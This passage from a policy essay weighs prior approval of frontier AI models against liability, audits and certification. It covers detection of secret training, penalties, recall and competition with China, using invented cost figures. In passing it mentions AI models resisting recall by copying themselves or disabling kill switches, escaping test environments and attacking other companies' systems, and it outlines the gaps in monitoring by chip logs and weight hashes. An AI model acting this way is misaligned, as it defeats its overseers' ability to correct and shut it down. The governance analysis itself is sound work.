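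It is unclear whether every company complied. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They also said that the findings posed no immediate threat and that they had restricted access to them. Three days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause.

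A request is much easier to defend in court than an order if compliance is really voluntary. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had "advised" distributors not to sell certain books, because the advice carried an implied threat of prosecution. Developers that remember what happened to Fable could argue that the government's requests also carry an implied threat. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which makes it harder to call compliance voluntary.

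If the government banned publication outright, the companies' own statement that the threat isn't immediate would be evidence against the ban, because a classic prior restraint requires an immediate threat. An order to stop running certain experiments might hold up better in court, because it restricts what a company does with its computers more than what it says.

The case for secrecy is strong while banks and hospitals still depend on encryption that these findings weaken. But two companies made their discoveries independently, so others may make them too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature standard, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at this work, because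 the world is choosing new encryption standards and needs to find the bad ones early. A sensible compromise would be to delay publishing attacks on systems in use but keep research on proposed standards open. Even that would be hard to enforce, because a mathematical project looks like any other use of a model.

### Detecting violations

Many violations of an approval law would leave no public trace. The two hardest to catch are training a model in secret and letting employees use an unapproved one.

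Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so a law could make them report any customer whose rentals could add up to a run above the threshold. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed something similar for foreign customers. This would catch a newcomer that rents a huge cluster, but not a developer that trains in its own data center or divides a run among several providers. The records also don't reveal what the chips are doing. Suppose the invented developer Thornbury has 100,000 chips serving customers and secretly uses 30,000 of them for training. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run reaches 10^26 operations in

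10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 96 days,

and the total number of chips in use never changes. Reports from cloud companies are even less useful against unapproved internal deployment, which may need only a few hundred chips.

Inspectors who visit a data center unannounced on four random days a year have about a one-in-seven chance of arriving during a violation that lasts two weeks. They do much better if the law makes the developer keep complete logs of what each chip ran, because they can then find violations that have already ended. Inspectors should compare those logs with records the developer doesn't control, such as chip purchases and electricity bills. They will still miss sites they don't know about and runs that somebody has falsely logged as customer traffic.

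An authority also needs to check that the model in use is the one it approved. It can keep a cryptographic hash of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This works only if the authority can hash the model that is actually running, and it raises false alarms because compressing a model to save memory also changes the hash. For a public service, officials can instead send the same questions to the approved and deployed models and compare the answers. Neither method catches a developer that keeps the weights but gives the model new tools or wider permissions. Nor can either method detect covert training, where there is no approved model to compare, or an internal model on servers the authority can't examine.

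Insiders are probably the best defense against secret training runs and secret use of models within a company. A large training run needs engineers, data center staff and people to pay the bills, and employees generally know which models they use. But a company can tell a small team that its lawyers have cleared everything, and state whistleblower laws exclude much of the workforce. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident confidentially but would not protect them from retaliation. An approval law should add that protection and a reward. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases, which can compensate for a ruined career.

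### Penalties and appeals

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with the chance of escaping it. Suppose an approval law copied the fine of $10 million a day from the FRONTIER Act, and Thornbury used an unapproved model internally for two weeks. The full fine would be $140 million, but if only the four random inspections could expose the violation, the expected fine would be

$140 million ÷ 7 = $20 million.

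Two weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than the fine. Better detection would help more than a bigger fine, because a court may hesitate to impose an enormous penalty. Since a company can treat a fine as a business expense, the law could also make executives personally liable for willful violations, with prison as a possible sentence, and let the agency refuse the company's next application.

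Companies need a fair appeal, especially when an agency can ruin a product by delaying its decision. Under both House bills, an order stays in force while the company appeals to the department. That is right for an emergency, but the appeal must then be decided quickly. When an agency wrongly refuses an application, a judge should usually send the application back to the agency with a deadline instead of approving the model, since judges can't run the tests. People outside the company should also be able to appeal. Neighbors of a proposed American nuclear plant can ask for a hearing on its licence, and without something similar an AI agency would face lawsuits only when it said no.

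### Recall and enforcement abroad

In principle, a company can recall a hosted model simply by turning off its servers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models might resist by copying themselves elsewhere or disabling the switch. Ordinary faults, like the one in OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September, are a more familiar problem. A sudden recall can also endanger a hospital that relies on the model, so the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider letting such users switch to a backup or an earlier version.

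None of this works for open weights, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. An order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's output, so a developer couldn't evade it by renaming a banned model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Officials could press websites to remove the file and cloud companies not to run it, which would make the model harder to use at scale, but private copies would remain. The bill requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases weights, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

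A developer can also move abroad. American courts can fine a foreign company that has customers or property in the United States, but they can do little about one that trains a model abroad and uses it only there. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow overseas investigations "consistent with applicable law", which in practice usually means getting the other government's permission.

Effective enforcement abroad would require governments to agree to use compatible thresholds, share records of chip sales and large training runs, and carry out each other's suspension orders. Every member would also have to admit inspectors or face a penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips. Satellite images and sales records could still reveal a large data center in a country that didn't join, but they wouldn't show whether it was training a model or running one for users.

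## Choosing between liability, disclosure, audit and prior approval

Prior approval needs an agency, inspectors and probably years of litigation, so a legislature should check whether something cheaper would protect the public equally well. Liability is the obvious candidate. Developers can build and release what they like, but must pay damages when their models harm someone. The prospect of paying should make them careful, and nobody has to review models that cause no harm.

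### When lawsuits are enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives the standard way to choose between liability and rules set in advance. Steven Shavell, an economist, bases the choice on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A developer knows its own model better than any official does, which mostly favours liability, because liability leaves the developer free to choose its precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation but concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated tradeoffs. The developer's advantage is smaller for rare catastrophes, because it hasn't seen one either. Developers can also miss failures in testing, as OpenAI did in 2026 with failures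 that appeared only when employees used the model. Officials may also have intelligence that the developer lacks.

Ability to pay points strongly the other way. Suppose Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, has $50 billion in assets and plans to release a model with a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is

0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion,

but Thornbury can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only

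0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion.

Removing this risk would be worth up to $10 billion to society but only up to $1 billion to Thornbury. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums make a company pay for its risk in advance, even though it has no more assets to lose than before. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against claims it would never have to pay. This works fairly well for pollution. For Thornbury's model, though, an insurer would have to charge about $10 billion and find $500 billion if the worst happened. A law could realistically require enough insurance for ordinary accidents, but not for a loss of that size.

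Lawfare points out that frontier developers already face considerable exposure to lawsuits, because tort law, the law on compensation for harm, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A business whose files an AI agent deleted would know whom to sue. It would be much harder to trace an epidemic to advice a chatbot gave a year earlier, and the developer would blame the criminal who used it. In negligence cases, American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which could make up much of the damage from a cyberattack. If victims had an even chance of winning, Thornbury's expected liability would fall to $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

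Liability costs less to run than prior approval in most industries, because courts get involved only after something goes wrong, while an agency has to examine safe products too. But an agency for frontier AI would have very few developers to examine. If it employed 200 specialists at $500,000 each, it would spend $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm from Thornbury's one model. Approval gets expensive when it delays useful products.

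Catastrophic risks from frontier models therefore look like the activities that Shavell thought governments should restrict directly, mainly serious hazards to health or the environment. Courts can handle the harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice. Shavell's companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is better in general and that using both usually works best, because regulators lack information and companies can escape paying. Amodei reached the same conclusion in November 2026, wanting regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

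The two can also reinforce each other. Courts often look to regulations and industry standards when deciding whether a company was careless. A jury can compare what the company did with a published safety framework.

### An example with invented numbers

Even if some direct regulation makes sense, requiring prior approval may not be worth the cost. Nobody knows the real costs and benefits, but working through an example with made-up numbers shows which of them matter to the decision.

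Suppose again that a new model has a 2% chance of being unsafe and that an unsafe one would cause $500 billion in harm. A review before release catches 60% of unsafe models. It costs $3 billion in delay per model and wrongly refuses 5% of safe models, at a loss of $10 billion each. Only the size of the harm is based on a published warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

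The review prevents an expected

0.02 × 0.60 × $500 billion = $6 billion

in harm per model, and it costs

$3 billion + (0.98 × 0.05 × $10 billion) ≈ $3.5 billion.

The net gain is about $2.5 billion. If p is the chance that a model is unsafe, the review breaks even, in billions of dollars, when

300p = 3 + 0.5(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 1.2%. Below that, the public would be better off without the review.

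| What changes | Harm avoided | Delay and wrong refusals | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $6.0 billion | $3.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Review catches 30% of unsafe models | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Review catches 90% | $9.0 billion | $3.5 billion | +$5.5 billion |
| Harm is $100 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.5 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| Harm is $1 trillion | $12.0 billion | $3.5 billion | +$8.5 billion |
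| Review refuses 20% of safe models | $6.0 billion | $5.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |

The result depends mainly on the detection rate and the size of the harm. To break even with the other figures unchanged, the review has to catch at least 35% of unsafe models. Changing only the size of the harm, the break-even point is $291 billion. Wrong refusals matter less, since the agency would have to refuse about 31% of safe models to wipe out the gain. Timing also matters a great deal, because a review at release can't prevent harm from earlier theft or internal use. If half of the harm came from those sources, the gain would become a loss of about $0.5 billion.

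This calculation makes approval look better than it should because it compares approval with doing nothing. Suppose an independent audit finds the same 60% of unsafe models at negligible cost and without delaying the safe ones. If developers hold back half of the models that fail, the audit prevents $3 billion in expected harm, which beats the $2.5 billion net gain from approval. Approval is better only if developers would hold back fewer than about 42% of the models that fail. OpenAI delayed several models in 2026, so developers do act on some warnings, but there is no comparable evidence about a developer that is losing a close race.

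A probability-weighted average treats a 2% chance of losing $500 billion like a certain loss of $10 billion. That is reasonable for a bad cyberattack, but no dollar figure is sensible for a disaster that might kill most people, and the result then mostly reflects the probability one assumed.

### Approval and user confidence

In the example, approval only hurts the people who would have used the model. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, has argued that approval can also help them. Patients can't tell a good new drug from a useless one, so without a trusted check they may avoid both. An agency that removes most of the bad drugs makes people more willing to try the rest, which gives honest companies more reason to invest.

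Suppose a hospital would gain $10 million from a safe AI agent and lose $40 million from an unsafe one. If a quarter of the agents on sale are unsafe and the hospital can't tell which, buying one has an expected value of

(0.75 × $10 million) − (0.25 × $40 million) = −$2.5 million,

so the hospital buys nothing. If approval cuts the unsafe share to 10%, the expected value rises to $5 million. The makers of safe agents gain a customer, which may be worth more to them than the delay cost.

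This argument suits medical and industrial applications better than frontier models. Developers already sell general-purpose models to huge numbers of customers without approval. The worst risks also fall largely on bystanders, so a customer may be happy with a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customers' confidence can also do harm if the agency's tests are poor, because customers may stop making their own checks. Carpenter himself doubts that AI has the well-defined risks that made drug approval work. If buyers only want reassurance, a voluntary certificate could give them most of it without banning uncertified products.

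### What each option needs in order to work

Some critics reject licensing because no government is ready to run it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concludes that all four have feasibility problems. A rule can fail to reduce the risk that prompted it, or create new harm. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who must apply, and standards for tests before sale. Creating these would take months, if not years. A badly designed licensing system could also hinder safety research and give a few rich companies more of the market.

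Events since then have supported the general warning. California's disclosure law took effect, but its definition of an incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A register is simple to set up, but it depends on a threshold that goes out of date. Auditors still lack agreed criteria. These approaches therefore share the problem with licensing, but licensing does more damage when it goes wrong, because a mistaken refusal keeps a useful model away from everyone.

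The findings are most useful for deciding what to do first. A small office can start collecting reports within a year, and those reports help auditors and a later licensing agency decide what to look for. But a legislature that might want to require approval in 2029 must hire testers before then. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 design for an approval procedure, lists preparations that governments should begin well before they require approval for frontier models.

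### Who favours what in 2026

Positions on prior approval have changed quickly, including that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2023 he told a Senate hearing that his "number one" recommendation was a new agency to license AI, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was now in power, and Fortune (2025) described a hearing focused on beating China.

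By September 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company had asked for independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". It is unclear whether anyone could use those gates to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the evaluator in an earlier OpenAI proposal couldn't, which makes that earlier proposal closer to an audit than to a licence. Between 2023 and 2025 the politics had changed more than the evidence of danger, but the latest shift came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company.

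Anthropic now wants the government to have a veto. Amodei explains that it supported disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. He thinks Claude Mythos's hacking skill settled the matter, and he compares frontier models to aircraft. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

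Anthropic's proposal is milder than its comparison with aircraft suggests. An agency could stop further releases if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the developer could release its model without waiting for approval. The framework also suggests that the agency might have no right to act on its own view of the risk, or might have to ask a court for each remedy. These limits would make political abuse harder, but the agency might be unable to act if officials spotted a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed.

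Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compare the proposals of five large companies.

| Company | Who would check the model | Could the government block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing center, plus independent auditors | Not addressed |
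| Google | The developer certifies itself to a new industry-funded body; audit firms visit annually | No discretionary power |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | The government, with partly trained models and technical staff from the company | No |

The new body Google proposes would work under government supervision, and its auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process. Companies would get predictable dates and face little risk of a political refusal, but one with a bad process could pass. Meta rejects review before release because it thinks a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. An advantage of Meta's alternative is that officials would see a model during training, when they would see nothing under most proposals.

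The companies also disagree about state laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the end of November, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Many of their employees had already written to the government to ask for tools to slow AI if necessary, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July.

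Prior approval could hurt open-weight developers most. They can't promise to monitor users or recall a model, so an agency that requires either would have to refuse every open release. Google joined a July 2026 statement endorsing open-weight models, and Microsoft acknowledges an unresolved tension between openness and security. Disclosure and testing before release would be much easier for these developers to comply with than conditions that continue after it.

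Many civil society critics want strong rules but don't trust the companies to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects both Trump's claim that no regulation is necessary and a solution designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Pielemeier and colleagues ask for rules based on human rights that clearly assign liability, which most company proposals cover briefly.

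Free-market critics instead suspect the companies of regulatory capture. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made that charge against Amodei's latest plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive in October. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for Amodei's ideas outside the company.

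Regulatory capture is a danger, since large companies can best afford a review and help to shape it. But a developer below both financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework would have no obligations under it, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine its thresholds closely, but it doesn't settle whether the rule would prevent harm.

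### Mixed designs

A government can reward developers that agree to be checked without banning those that refuse. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. The maker of a certified system would pay for harm only if it had been careless, while the maker of an uncertified one would pay regardless of fault. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) updates the idea for frontier models. Private bodies under government supervision would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A weaker version, which a supporter described to MeriTalk, would let a developer use its certificate as evidence that it had met a standard of care.

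How well this works depends on what certification costs. Thornbury's expected liability for a catastrophe was $1 billion. Suppose courts would find carelessness in 30% of cases. Certification would then save Thornbury

70% × $1 billion = $700 million.

A judgment-proof company, which can't pay for all the harm a disaster would cause, doesn't fear the full cost of one. It would pay for a $10 million audit to get the savings that optional certification offers, but it wouldn't accept a review that costs $3 billion in delay. Optional certification can therefore spread cheap precautions, but it won't persuade such a company to postpone a valuable launch.

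Victims also lose some of their right to compensation in return for a check that may be shallow. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from liability under state law. That seems right for catastrophic risks, where liability is already too weak. For ordinary accidents, Scherer's version of the trade is fair, since victims can still sue a careless company.

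Another mixed design requires approval only for models above a certain level of danger. In the invented example, reviewing a model with a 2% chance of being unsafe would gain $2.5 billion, while reviewing one with a 0.1% chance would lose $3.2 billion, so reviewing one of each would be worse than reviewing neither. The law therefore needs a cheap first test to decide which models get full review, with disclosure and audits for the rest. Missing dangerous models would undo the benefit, so the test should err on the side of sending too many to full review.

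Duties can also become stricter over time. OpenAI wants governments to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow, and Anthropic suggests starting with lighter enforcement. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules than he now proposes. The weakness of all these plans is that somebody has to decide when to tighten the rules, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act.

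A legislature could avoid the wait by writing the triggers for stricter duties into the first law. Developers might at first only have to publish their test results. If an independent tester found that any model could break into well-defended networks unaided, developers would need approval to release models, starting 90 days later. If a model escaped its test environment and entered another company's systems, its developer would also need approval for internal use. The law should name who decides whether each trigger has been met. It could also relax a duty after, say, three years of reviews that found no problems, since agencies rarely give up powers on their own.

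### Delay and competition with China

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would speed up medical research or find flaws in hospital software, people may die because it was withheld for six months. Officials also have more reason to delay than to approve, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but seldom notices a good one that came late. Deadlines and narrow criteria help limit delay, and an agency can let medical researchers or security teams use a model under supervision while it finishes the review.

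The usual form of the objection in Washington is that China won't wait. It could be decisive if its premise is right. In the invented example, the whole gain from approval disappears if the delay adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing a technological lead worth $500 billion:

0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion.

Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei's reply as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips. But in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

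How much lead a country loses depends on which stage the rule delays. If officials take two months to review each finished model, the developer can train the next one during the review. Customers get every model two months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer must wait two months before each of three consecutive training runs, it falls six months behind. Amodei proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Over three generations, these pauses would also add up, to between six and nine months. They address the danger he worries about most, AI that improves AI faster than people can check it, but the China objection applies most strongly to this kind of rule.

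A release review is easier to justify. Military and intelligence agencies could use a model while its public launch waited, so a late launch needn't weaken national defense. China also reviews AI services before public launch, although it does not review their training. Meta's warning about a month's delay is more plausible for sales abroad, where a customer may choose the first good model available.

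The objection would be much weaker if China slowed down too. Anthropic has suggested slowing AI that improves itself through something like the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Checking what a data center is computing is much harder than counting missiles, so such a treaty would probably have to wait for better verification. Until then, a law could shorten the required pauses whenever testers found that a rival had nearly caught up. That would protect the lead but weaken the precautions just as the race became most dangerous.
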